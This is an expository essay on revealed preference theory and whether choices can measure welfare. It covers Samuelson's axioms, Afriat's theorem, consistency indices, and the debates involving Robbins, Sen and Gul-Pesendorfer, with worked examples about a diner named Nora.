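# Revealed preference as a standard of welfare: the theory, Gul and Pesendorfer's "mindless economics", and its critics

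## Choice, preference and welfare: three ideas and the steps between them

In economics, revealed preference theory describes what people prefer by what they choose. The American economist Paul Samuelson started it in 1938, and economists now use its methods to infer preferences from purchases. Many also treat those preferences as the measure of how well off people are. In cost-benefit analysis, for example, which governments use to judge roads, dams and safety rules, analysts estimate what people would pay for a project and count the sum as a benefit to them. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have long disputed whether choices can show how well off people are. Much of the dispute is about two small steps, from choice to preference and from preference to welfare, which are easy to mistake for one.

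### From a dessert to a judgement about welfare

A waiter offers Nora chocolate cake or fruit salad, and she takes the cake. This is a choice, an event that anyone at the table could see. Economists call the set of options open to her a menu. A choice function is a rule that gives the option or options she would pick from each menu she might face.

A preference is a ranking, and it can include desserts that this restaurant has never served. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics*, economists usually assume that the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two desserts, Nora either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if she prefers cake to fruit salad and fruit salad to sorbet, she prefers cake to sorbet. It is debatable what kind of thing the ranking is. In ordinary speech it is a state of Nora's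 mind. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter, defends the same view for economics, arguing that preferences are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices.

Welfare is how well Nora's life goes for her. It covers more than the next ten minutes, since the cake might taste wonderful but harm her later.

Two inferences connect choice, preference and welfare. If Nora chooses cake over fruit salad, we infer that she prefers cake, and from that preference we infer that she is better off with cake. *Preferences versus opportunities* (2024), an article on the foundations of welfare economics, attributes both inferences to the standard approach, which assumes that choices are a reliable guide to preferences and that satisfying preferences is the standard of welfare. The economist Michael Woodford adds that for this to work, the standard theory must assume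 that people have stable preferences, know them fully, and always choose the option they rank highest.

Each step can fail while the other holds. Nora may like fruit salad best but choose cake because she wrongly thinks this salad contains kiwi, to which she is allergic. Her choice then doesn't show that she prefers cake to the salad actually on offer. Or she may prefer to have the cake because her son wants to share it, though she would enjoy the fruit more. Her order then reveals her preference correctly, but that preference is a poor guide to her own good. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) raise this kind of problem for cost-benefit analysis, which needs both steps because it takes willingness to pay as a sign of preference and preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare. They point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested,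 and that even a self-interested person with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for her.

### Why economists gave up measuring pleasure

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, written in the 1780s, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that pleasure and pain determine both what people do and what they ought to do. By the utility of an object he meant its tendency to produce pleasure, benefit or happiness, or to prevent their opposites. The interest of a community was the sum of its members' interests, and a government measure was good if it added more to the community's happiness than it took away. On this view, a single quantity explains why Nora took the cake and measures how much good it did her. That quantity can also be added to the waiter's.

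The economists who rebuilt the theory of prices in the 1870s still treated happiness as a quantity. William Stanley Jevons held that consumers spread their spending so that one more dollar's worth of any good would add the same amount to their happiness. Nobody could measure that amount, though Francis Edgeworth wished for a "hedonimeter" that could. The historian of economics Hands (2007) argues in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* that the theory ran into trouble because scientists changed what they would accept as an observation. John Stuart Mill, a strict empiricist, had accepted introspection as evidence. By the early twentieth century scientists no longer did, and a theory of demand that rested on inner feelings looked unscientific. The Russian economist Eugene Slutsky wrote in 1915 that economics would have a solid basis only once it was completely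 independent of psychological assumptions.

Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, had already solved this problem by recognising that the theory of demand needs only a person's ranking of the options, not amounts of pleasure, and that behaviour can reveal only the ranking. Hicks and Allen (1934) spelled out the argument in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*. A utility function always gives a ranking, since higher numbers go with preferred positions, but one cannot work back from a ranking to a single function because many functions fit it. Suppose Nora ranks five desserts, from worst to best, as jelly, sorbet, fruit salad, apple pie and cake. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 record that order, as do 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. On the first list, cake beats apple pie by as much as sorbet beats jelly. On the second, the gaps are 9 and 3. Nora would order the same desserts whichever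 list was correct, so her choices cannot show how much more she enjoys one than another.

If a function *u* represents her ranking, then so does *f*(*u*) for any strictly increasing *f*. Utility of this kind is ordinal because the numbers show only the order in which she ranks things, not how strongly she feels about them.

Hicks and Allen then had to show that economics could live on so little. Their replacement for marginal utility was the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good Y that would just make up for the loss of a small unit of another good X. If one insists on writing it with utilities, it is a ratio:

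(∂*u*/∂*X*) / (∂*u*/∂*Y*)

Replacing *u* with an increasing function *f*(*u*) multiplies both marginal utilities in the ratio by *f*′(*u*), which cancels. The ratio is therefore the same for every list of numbers that represents the same ranking. A consumer facing market prices gains by swapping one good for another until this ratio equals the ratio of the goods' prices, so demand theory could explain purchases without measuring pleasure.

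Hicks and Allen still used the language of welfare when they defined the marginal rate of substitution. They wrote that a person who received less than the compensating quantity would be "worse off", and "better off" with more. Bentham could have used the same words to mean an amount of happiness. In the new theory, the words were based only on the person's preference ranking, so "better off" either meant "in a position she prefers" or was a claim about welfare that the theory did not justify.

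### Comparing Nora with somebody else

Ordinal numbers cause a second difficulty when more than one person is involved. English economists had commonly argued for redistribution from the premise that the more income a person has, the less an extra pound adds to her utility. They inferred that an extra pound adds less for the rich than for the poor, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, provided that production does not suffer. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted the premise about each person but rejected the comparison between people.

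Robbins wrote that if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A, on £1,000 a year, gets more satisfaction from his income than B does from twice as much, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. A blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". If a visitor from another civilisation declared that members of his caste felt ten times as much satisfaction as their inferiors, Robbins thought that one could mock him or rage at him but could not refute him. People make such comparisons every day, and it may be convenient in public finance to treat everyone's capacity for satisfaction as equal. For Robbins that is a value judgement, which economists should present as one. According to Marc Fleurbaey in the Stanford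 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Robbins explained in 1981 that he had never meant to dismiss such judgements and thought them necessary.

Many economists nevertheless concluded that they should do without them, which left little to judge policies by except the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the kitchen has sent Nora the fruit salad and her friend Omar the cake, and each would rather have the other's plate. Swapping is a Pareto improvement, and we can tell this without knowing whether Nora likes cake more than Omar likes fruit. But if only one slice of cake is left and both of them want it, the criterion doesn't determine who should have it. Most public policies raise the same problem, because they help some people at the expense of others.

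Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the Pareto criterion in 1939. Kaldor's version approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers out of their gains, whether or not they do. Fleurbaey's entry records the objections that losers who receive nothing are still losers, and that such tests tend to favour the rich, who can offer large sums for whatever they want. Cost-benefit analysis often relies on a similar test, which adds up what everybody would pay.

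The definition of a Pareto improvement is also ambiguous, in a way that matters more here than the compensation tests. "Better off" can mean "in a position she prefers", or it can refer to some independent notion of well-being. The swap of desserts is certainly an improvement in the first sense. Calling it an improvement in well-being requires the second inference, from preference to welfare, for both Nora and Omar. Robbins saw the difference and did not draw that inference. He wrote that "equilibrium is just equilibrium", and that although a market in equilibrium may satisfy demand as fully as possible, this does not show that the outcome is desirable.

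### Three doctrines with one name, and a fourth claim

People who argue about revealed preference theory are often arguing about different things. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates three.

The oldest of the three ideas is a research programme. Samuelson wanted to remove unobservable things such as utility from economics and to derive the laws of demand from a rule that choices be consistent. Later economists changed the purpose of his work as they extended it, since their theorems show how to construct a utility function from a record of choices. Economists now use such functions for prediction. For example, an economist who has a list of what Nora ordered in twenty restaurants can fit a ranking and forecast her order in the next one.

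Another thesis is that economists should count only choices as evidence. On this view, survey answers, reported happiness and brain scans are irrelevant, even to the question of what Nora wants. This is stricter than Robbins's position, since he was content to settle a dispute about A's preferences by asking A.

The most contested doctrine concerns what preferences are. It holds that "Nora prefers cake to fruit salad" means only that she would take cake, in certain circumstances, when fruit salad is available. Beck, who rejects this view, calls it a narrow form of behaviourism because it covers only the technical vocabulary of economics. An economist who holds it can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind, while at work she uses the same verb as shorthand for a pattern in choices. The opposing view, mentalism, takes preferences in economics to be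 states of mind that help to cause choices. If behaviourism were right, it would support the thesis about evidence, since there would be no preference behind the choices for a survey or a scan to detect.

Welfare enters only with a fourth claim, that choice either defines welfare or is the best measure of it. If choice defines welfare, Nora cannot have been wrong to take the cake. She could have been wrong if choice only measures welfare, so anyone defending that version must argue that every other measure is worse. Defenders of the fourth claim often appeal to consumer sovereignty, the principle that Nora's own choices, not an expert's opinion, should settle what counts as good for her.

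One can accept any of the three doctrines and still reject the fourth claim. This is easiest to see with the research programme. A restaurant owner who predicts Nora's orders perfectly knows how much cake to bake, but has learned nothing about whether cake is good for her.

Someone can accept the thesis about evidence and take no position on welfare, or even hold that choices cannot settle questions of welfare. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) work within the traditional approach of inferring preferences from behaviour alone. They argue that even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers, behaviour could never reveal which situations make people better off.

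Behaviourism about preference makes the fourth claim harder to defend in one respect, though it may look closer to that claim than the other two doctrines do. If "prefers cake" means no more than "takes cake when fruit salad is there", the inference from choice to preference is safe, because its conclusion hardly goes beyond its premise. But to get from preference to welfare, a behaviourist must then explain why the bare fact that Nora takes the cake should make it good for her. If a preference is instead Nora's considered judgement, as a mentalist holds, it is at least some reason to think that cake is good for her. But inferring that judgement from her order is risky, since she could also have ordered cake in haste or because she was mistaken about the ingredients. It is hard to find one meaning of "preference" that makes both inferences safe.

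The fourth claim doesn't depend on the other three either. Preferentialism, a family of philosophical views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, holds that only the satisfaction of people's preferences has intrinsic value. Someone who accepts this can still doubt that choices reveal preferences. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, by contrast, leave preference out of their definition of welfare. In Bernheim's summary in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, their method defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without assumptions about hidden objectives that may be impossible to verify. They designed it for people whose choices do not fit a single consistent ranking.

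Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two Princeton economists, offer the most combative defence of choice. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue against using psychology and brain science to test economic models, and against judging welfare by "true utility", meaning what makes people happy, instead of the utility that governs their choices. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had already objected, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe her choices, reflect her interests, represent her welfare and sum up her idea of what should be done. He wrote that a person with no use for those distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The American philosopher Daniel Hausman defends most of the ways economists use preferences to explain and predict, but he rejects defining preference by choice and defining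 welfare by preference.

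## The axioms of revealed preference and what they prove

Samuelson thought that Hicks and Allen had only partly removed utility from the theory of demand. Their theory still relied on the marginal rate of substitution, and they assumed that this rate changes in a regular way as a person gets more of one good and less of the other. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson asked how anyone could know that. If introspection is no guide to marginal utility, it is no guide to the ratio of two marginal utilities either. He suspected that economists believed the assumption only because it led to plausible demand curves, in which case it could hardly explain them. He wanted a theory without "vestigial traces of the utility concept", so he started from what consumers buy.

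### One rule about two purchases

Economists call a list of quantities, one for each good, a bundle. If *p* is a list of prices, then *p*·*x* is the cost of bundle *x*: multiply each quantity by its price and add up the results. Suppose Nora spends all the money she has with her on *x*₁ when prices are *p*₁, and all of it on *x*₂ when prices are *p*₂. Samuelson's rule, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference or WARP, is:

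if *p*₁·*x*₁ ≥ *p*₁·*x*₂ and *x*₁ ≠ *x*₂, then *p*₂·*x*₁ > *p*₂·*x*₂

The first half means that Nora could have afforded *x*₂ when she bought *x*₁. Economists then say that *x*₁ is "revealed preferred" to *x*₂. The second half means that she could not afford *x*₁ when she bought *x*₂.

WARP is easy to violate. On Monday a coffee costs $1 and a bun $2, and Nora buys one coffee and two buns for $5. Two coffees and one bun would have cost $4. On Tuesday the café swaps the prices, and she buys two coffees and one bun, again for $5, although Monday's order would now cost only $4. In the notation above, *p*₁ = (1, 2), *x*₁ = (1, 2), *p*₂ = (2, 1) and *x*₂ = (2, 1). WARP requires *p*₂·*x*₁ to be more than 5, but it is 4. Nora could not have made both purchases if she had one fixed ranking of the two orders and always bought the best she could afford.

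Samuelson got a surprising amount out of this one rule. Suppose prices change from *p* to *p*′, and Nora's income changes by just enough that her old bundle *x* would use it up. She buys *x*′ instead. Since she could still have bought *x*, WARP implies that *x*′ was too expensive for her at the old prices, so *p*·(*x*′ − *x*) > 0. Both bundles cost the same at the new prices, so *p*′·(*x*′ − *x*) = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives

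(*p*′ − *p*)·(*x*′ − *x*) < 0

If only the price of coffee rose, this means she buys less coffee. The result is a law of demand, derived without using utility or a rate of substitution.

### Why pairs are not enough

The following week Nora has $2 a day for lunch, and the café sells three dishes at prices that change daily.

| Day | Soup | Salad | Sandwich | Nora buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
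| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | soup |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | salad |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | sandwich |

No two of these purchases conflict. She took soup on Monday when she could have had salad, but on Tuesday, when she took salad, soup was too expensive. The same holds for salad and sandwich and for sandwich and soup. WARP compares purchases two at a time, so hers satisfy it. Yet she has revealed a preference for soup over salad, salad over sandwich, and sandwich over soup, and no ranking of the three dishes fits all three preferences.

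The Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the strong axiom, or SARP. One bundle is indirectly revealed preferred to another if a chain of purchases connects them, as Monday's and Tuesday's lunches connect soup to sandwich through salad. SARP rules out any chain, however long, that starts at one bundle, passes through at least one different bundle and returns to the first. Houthakker worked with a whole demand function, a rule that gives what a person would buy at every combination of prices and income. Somebody who maximizes a well-behaved utility function obviously satisfies the strong axiom. Houthakker proved the converse, that a demand function that satisfies the axiom could have come from maximizing such a utility function.

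When there are only two goods, the weak axiom is enough to rule out cycles like the one above, as Hugh Rose proved in 1958. With three goods, a cycle can occur without any two purchases conflicting, even if we watch Nora at every possible set of prices. Alan Isaac's lecture notes on the theory recount how the mathematician David Gale showed this in 1960 by constructing a demand function that satisfies the weak axiom everywhere but violates the strong one.

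Economists knew of the same gap in another form, the symmetry of the Slutsky matrix. This matrix shows how Nora's purchases of each good change when each price in turn rises slightly and she is given just enough money to still buy her old bundle. If she is maximizing a utility function, the matrix must be symmetric: the effect of tea's price on her purchases of coffee equals the effect of coffee's price on her purchases of tea. This equality isn't intuitive, but it is the calculus version of ruling out cycles. Roughly, if symmetry fails, someone could lead her through a loop of small price changes in which each purchase is revealed at least as good as the last, and bring her back to the original prices with less than she started with.

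WARP implies the law of demand described above, but not symmetry. According to Beck, Samuelson dismissed this in 1938, writing that he could not see that it was "really an important problem", particularly for economists willing to do without utility. After Houthakker showed that the strong axiom also implies symmetry, Samuelson presented the full equivalence with utility theory as the goal of his work.

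### From a list of receipts to a utility function

Researchers observe a finite list of purchases, never a demand function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat asked what can be inferred from such a list.

He first had to allow for ties. Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 and Nora, with $2 to spend, buys two coffees one day and two teas the next. She could have afforded either order on both days, so she breaks the weak and the strong axiom, although she may simply not mind which she drinks. Write *x* R *y* if Nora bought *x* when *y* cost no more, and *x* P *y* if she bought *x* when *y* cost strictly less. The generalized axiom, GARP, rules out a chain

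*x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ with *x*ₖ P *x*₁

The condition therefore allows a cycle as long as each bundle Nora passes up in it would have cost the same as the one she bought. Her choices of coffee and tea satisfy it, but the orders of coffee and buns and the three lunches violate it. Afriat called it cyclical consistency, and the American economist Hal Varian gave it its present name in 1982.

Ties also create a danger for the theory. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out, a constant utility function fits any list of purchases at all, because a person who is indifferent between everything may buy anything. So to have any content, the theory must assume that near every bundle there is another that Nora likes better. Economists call this local non-satiation. Afriat's theorem then states that for any finite list of prices and purchases,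 four conditions are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference ranking fits the list, in that each purchase was at least as good as anything else Nora could have afforded at the time.
2. The list satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers *λ*ₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that for all purchases *s* and *t*, *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the list.

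The third condition, the Afriat inequalities, is central to the theorem. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that *u*ₜ can be read as the utility of purchase *t* and *λ*ₜ as the extra utility of one more dollar at the time. The term *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) is how much more bundle *s* would have cost than the bundle Nora bought. The utility of *s* can therefore exceed that of *t* by no more than the utility those extra dollars would have given her.

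In Dziewulski and colleagues' version, one finds the numbers by first sorting the purchases into tiers, starting with those that no other purchase strictly beats, directly or through a chain. Purchases in the top tier get *u* = 0 and *λ* = 1. Each purchase in the next tier gets a *u* low enough to respect the ceilings set by the tier above, and then a *λ* high enough that the ceilings it sets are not below the utilities in that higher tier. Such a *λ* always exists because Nora could not afford the higher purchases when she made the lower one. GARP guarantees that purchases within a tier do not conflict.

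Given the numbers, the utility function is

*U*(*x*) = the smallest, over all purchases *t*, of *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ)

Each purchase defines a sloping plane, and the value of *U* at any bundle is the height of the lowest plane there. This *U* fits Nora's purchases. If she could have afforded a bundle *y* at purchase *t*, then *y* cost no more than *x*ₜ. Its height on plane *t* is therefore at most *u*ₜ, and so *U*(*y*) is at most *u*ₜ. The inequalities ensure that *U*(*x*ₜ) is exactly *u*ₜ, so no bundle she could have afforded has higher utility than the one she bought.

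Take a better-behaved Nora. When a coffee costs $1 and a bun $2, she buys three coffees and one bun for $5. When the prices swap, she buys one coffee and three buns, also for $5. Each order would have cost $7 on the other day, so she never turned down one for the other. Setting both *u*'s to 0 and both *λ*'s to 1 satisfies the inequalities, since 0 ≤ 0 + 2. With *c* coffees and *b* buns, the formula gives

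*U* = the smaller of *c* + 2*b* − 5 and 2*c* + *b* − 5

and both orders get a utility of 0. According to this function Nora is indifferent between them. But if we set the first *u* to 1 and leave the second at 0, the inequalities still hold, and the new function puts the first order on top. Swapping the two numbers reverses the ranking. All three functions fit her receipts perfectly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that many different utility functions may be consistent with the same finite data. More purchases narrow the range, but a researcher who reports "the" utility function behind a list of purchases has picked one from a crowd, and the members may disagree about exactly the comparison that a policy turns on.

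The theorem's second surprise is that its first condition, which requires very little, is equivalent to its fourth, which requires a lot. If a utility function is concave, a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Nora may in fact hate mixtures. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that a finite number of observations can never reveal that a person's utility function lacks concavity, continuity or monotonicity. If any sensible utility function fits her purchases, so does one that is continuous, concave and monotone. This result depends on linear prices, at which ten coffees cost ten times as much as one. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that with bulk discounts or other nonlinear prices, data can reveal a dislike of mixtures.

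### Testing, and measuring a near miss

Varian turned the theorem into a routine that a computer can run in moments. The routine calculates what each bundle would have cost at the prices of every other purchase. It marks each pair in which Nora could have afforded the second bundle when she bought the first, then follows chains of marks to find indirect links. She fails the test if one bundle is revealed preferred to another, directly or through a chain, but was strictly cheaper when she bought the other.

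Passing the test may be weak evidence that a shopper is rational. Isaac, following the economist Robert Pollak, observes that nobody can fail it if the budget lines do not cross. If Nora's income doubles every year while prices barely move, she can afford all her old bundles each year and none of her future ones, so she cannot contradict herself whatever she buys. Even when budget lines do cross, a shopper may pass by luck. In the example of the two days of coffee and buns, suppose that someone picks a point at random on each day's budget line, with fractions of a bun allowed. On either day, the chance that she picks a bundle she could also afford on the other day is one in three. She breaks GARP only if this happens on both days, which has a chance of one in nine, so eight out of nine random shoppers would pass.

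Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers report this figure, the share of random shoppers who fail, as the power of a test. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe another measure, predictive success, which is the pass rate of real shoppers minus that of random ones. If 92% of real shoppers passed the two-day test, its predictive success would be only about 0.03.

Failing may mean little too, since one slip in a hundred purchases is enough. In 1972 Afriat proposed an index of how bad a failure is. Choose a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count *x*ₜ as revealed preferred to *x* only if

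*e* *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*x*

so that only a bundle sufficiently cheaper than the one Nora bought counts as evidence against her. The efficiency index is the highest *e* at which the purchases stop violating GARP. In the first example Nora spends $5 on each day and turns down a bundle that costs $4. The conflict disappears once *e* falls to 4/5, so her index is 0.8. For the three lunches it is 0.5, because on each day the dish she turned down cost half as much as the one she bought.

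In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) interpreted the shortfall from 1 as the fraction of income that a person "wastes", and used measures of this kind to argue that 38 hospital patients were very close to consistency. An index by Federico Echenique and colleagues measures the share of a person's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting her inconsistent choices. Suppose a trader knows both of Nora's habits. On Monday she holds one coffee and two buns, worth $5. Her Tuesday purchase suggests that she would swap them for two coffees and a bun, which the trader can buy for $4, so he gains $1. On Tuesday he makes the opposite swap and gains another $1. He has extracted $2 of the $10 she spent, or 20%.

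The word "waste" implies that Nora had a goal she could have reached for less, but no single goal can explain her purchases. It would be safer to say that a person with a stable ranking would have had to overspend by a fifth to make the same purchases. *Revealed Rationality* also points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose that on Monday, with coffees and buns at $1 each, Nora buys two coffees. On Tuesday buns cost $2, and she buys two of them for $4 when two coffees would still cost $2. Her choices violate GARP, and Tuesday's looks expensive. But the two orders cost the same on Monday, so the slightest reduction in *e* removes Monday's evidence of a preference, and the index still equals 1.

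### Choices from any menu

People often choose from a menu of a few distinct options rather than from a budget, as voters, patients and diners do. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1959 that the weak axiom should apply to these choices too. If Nora picks cake when fruit salad is available, she should never pick fruit salad when cake is available, whatever else is on the menu.

The change matters because, with small menus, the weak axiom does imply the strong one. The argument uses a condition called contraction consistency: if Nora picks cake from a menu, and the restaurant then runs out of some of the other desserts, she still picks cake. Suppose that, offered two desserts at a time, she picks cake over fruit salad, fruit salad over sorbet, and sorbet over cake. As with the lunches, no two of these choices conflict. But if she picks cake when offered all three, contraction consistency requires her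 to pick it when only cake and sorbet are left, and she doesn't. Picking fruit salad or sorbet from the full menu would likewise contradict one of her earlier choices. Gale's shopper could satisfy the weak axiom while violating the strong one because no budget offers her exactly three bundles and nothing in between.

If Nora always picks exactly one option, and we know her choice from every finite menu, contraction consistency alone guarantees that some ranking fits all her choices. If she may declare ties, a ranking also requires that when two options tie on a small menu, she never accepts one and rejects the other once the menu is enlarged. Sen showed in 1971 that it is enough to check the weak axiom on menus of two and three options. For ten desserts, that cuts the number of menus from 1,013 to 165. Even so, nobody will ever observe Nora choosing from 165 menus in the same mood. The choice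 function in these theorems therefore consists mostly of hypothetical choices, and the evidence for it is the much smaller set of choices she has actually made.

Marcel Richter had found a version in 1966 that does not require choices from every menu. In it, *x* is revealed preferred to *y* if Nora accepts *x* from some menu that contains *y*, and strictly so if she also rejects *y* from that menu. Richter's congruence axiom rules out cycles of revealed preference that contain a strict link. He proved that, whatever menus Nora has faced, her choices satisfy the axiom if and only if there is a ranking whose best options on each menu are exactly the ones she accepts. The options can be desserts, candidates or medical treatments. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) extends the result by giving conditions on the menus under which the same axiom also guarantees a ranking that favours mixtures.

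Sen asked whether Arrow's extension was as natural as it seemed. If the weak axiom is a principle of rational choice, it should hold in restaurants as well as in shops. If it is a hypothesis about behaviour, it has to be tested in each setting, which Sen remarked economists seldom did. He also came to think the axiom was wrong as a principle, and later described sensible people who violate contraction consistency.

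### Samuelson's moving target

Samuelson changed his mind about the purpose of revealed preference theory. In 1938 he wanted to derive the results of demand theory without utility. In 1948 he used revealed preference to construct a person's indifference map, the set of curves that join bundles she ranks equally, from her purchases. In 1950 he welcomed Houthakker's proof as the completion of a programme to find "the full empirical implications" of ordinal utility theory for demand. By 1953 he thought that, in principle, convenience was the only reason to choose between revealed preference and ordinal utility theory.

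In *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006, first published in the 1970s), Wong argues that these aims conflict. A theory built to get rid of preferences cannot also be a method for discovering them, since nobody would look for an indifference map without first accepting that people have one. He also asks why anyone who objected to ordinal utility theory would celebrate a proof that its replacement is equivalent to it, and he is puzzled that two theories could be logically equivalent when only one is supposed to be observable. Wong denies that Samuelson solved any of the three problems, and he thinks later work by Arrow, Afriat and Richter does not help, because the fault lies in how Samuelson conceived the problems.

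Historians disagree about how much Samuelson changed his mind. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews everything he wrote on utility as a doctoral student and concludes that he advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938, within months of publishing his famous note. On this account, the picture of the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to abolish utility is largely false. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that revealed preference has always been a broad framework containing several sharply different theories.

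Given Moscati's dates, Samuelson may not have been inconsistent over the long run, but Wong's logical point still holds, because Samuelson stated in the February note that he aimed to do without utility, and Houthakker's theorem does not achieve that. The puzzle about equivalence is easier to resolve. The two theories agree about purchases. If we take ordinal utility theory to be only a claim about purchases, it was always as observable as Samuelson's theory, so there was nothing to purge. But if we take it to describe a ranking in Nora's mind, it has further content that a theorem about purchases neither confirms nor removes.

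Wong's more sweeping verdict seems too harsh. Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a consumer's purchase records, and it is hard to see how a conceptual fault could invalidate his proof. But the proof cannot establish that the consumer actually has that utility function in mind.

### A utility function nobody had in mind

Suppose Nora never compares bundles. Her grandmother taught her to spend half her café money on coffee and half on buns, and she has done so ever since. Her purchases satisfy WARP, SARP and GARP at any prices, because someone trying to maximize the number of coffees multiplied by the number of buns would buy exactly the same things. An economist who used that function to predict her orders would never be wrong. Zheng (2020) notes in *Revealed Preference* that consistent shoppers behave as if they were maximizing, but need not follow any such procedure,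 consciously or otherwise.

The utility function also need not represent the shopper's own priorities. If Nora buys her father's groceries according to his doctor's priorities, such as limiting salt, her receipts may pass every test, and the utility function that fits them will represent the doctor's priorities.

A failure is just as hard to interpret. The theorems concern whether one unchanging ranking fits the entire list. If Nora's tastes changed between Monday and Tuesday, she could have violated WARP even though she bought what she liked best on both days. Isaac reports a more awkward case from Pollak. A coffee today may increase Nora's craving for coffee tomorrow, and if she were fully rational, she would allow for this by planning all her future purchases together. Her lifetime plan would then be a single choice from a single budget, with no other choice for it to be inconsistent with.

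To see where welfare enters, suppose coffees and buns cost $1 each and Nora has $12. Following her grandmother's rule, she buys six of each. The government then adds a $1 tax to each coffee and gives her back whatever she pays in tax. She now buys four coffees and eight buns, which cost $16, including $4 of tax that she gets back. She could have bought this bundle for $12 before the tax, but she bought six of each, so six of each is revealed preferred to four coffees and eight buns. Discussing taxes of this kind, Zheng concludes that the consumer is worse off, even with a full rebate.

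The axioms support that argument only up to the claim that one bundle is revealed preferred to the other. To conclude that Nora is worse off, one must also assume that the bundle she would buy is better for her. She never weighed six coffees against four, and she may well sleep better on four.

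## The case for taking choice as the measure of welfare

To say that the coffee tax makes Nora worse off, an economist has to assume that the coffees and buns she bought before the tax were better for her than the ones she buys after it. Economists have defended that assumption with four arguments, which they often treat as one. The first is that economists can observe people's choices but not their feelings. The second is that any other standard would bring in the economist's own values. The third is that people know their own circumstances better than officials do, and the fourth is that people have a right to make their own decisions, including bad ones. These arguments support different conclusions, and some of them depend on people choosing well.

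### A camera for $75

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), which shares its title with Bernheim's article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a car buyer who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. Suppose a government is considering making a $75 camera compulsory, and ten people are about to buy cars. Nora and two others would each pay up to $200 for a camera. Omar and the other six would each pay at most $40. For simplicity, this example leaves out harm to anyone the drivers might hit.

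If the buyers are free to choose, three of them buy a camera. Each gains $125 in consumer surplus, the difference between the most she would have paid and the price, for a total of $375. If the camera is compulsory, the other seven each pay $75 for something they value at $40, losing $35. Total surplus falls by $245, to $130. An analyst who measures welfare by choice would advise against the rule, without needing an opinion about cameras. Baujard (2022) notes in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics* that most cost-benefit analyses measure preferences in this way.

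Statisticians use the same reasoning when they add up a country's consumption at market prices. Shoppers swap one good for another until their marginal rate of substitution matches the ratio of the prices, so a $2 bun can count as much as two $1 coffees. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, explains that this works only if people buy solely to serve their own interests. If some buy out of moral principle or to follow a social norm, the price no longer measures how much the goods benefit the buyer.

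### What observability can support

People sometimes have good reason to lie about their feelings. The American economist Murray Rothbard made this point in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), when he discussed schemes to compensate the losers from a policy. If officials used questionnaires, everyone could collect money by claiming a loss, and one person who declared that no sum could console him would wreck the scheme. Choices are harder to fake, because a shopper who exaggerates her love of cameras by choosing one has to pay for it.

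In *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), the British economist Ian Little tried to rebuild welfare economics on this basis. He argued that the welfare theory of the time could rest directly on what individuals choose in markets, without utilitarian ideas about satisfaction. He also wanted to separate the parts of the theory that economists can verify from judgements about which policies are good. An economist can verify that Omar would choose the car without the camera, but no number of observed purchases can establish that it is good for him to have what he would choose.

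Samuelson made a similar distinction, calling a theorem meaningful only if data could conceivably refute it. Hands (2013), in *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*, points out that Samuelson admitted the theorems of welfare economics fail this test but still thought them legitimate. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks economists should never have applied such tests to welfare. He blames logical positivism, roughly the doctrine that a claim about the world is meaningful only if observation can check it, and argues that its unreflective use did great harm to the subject.

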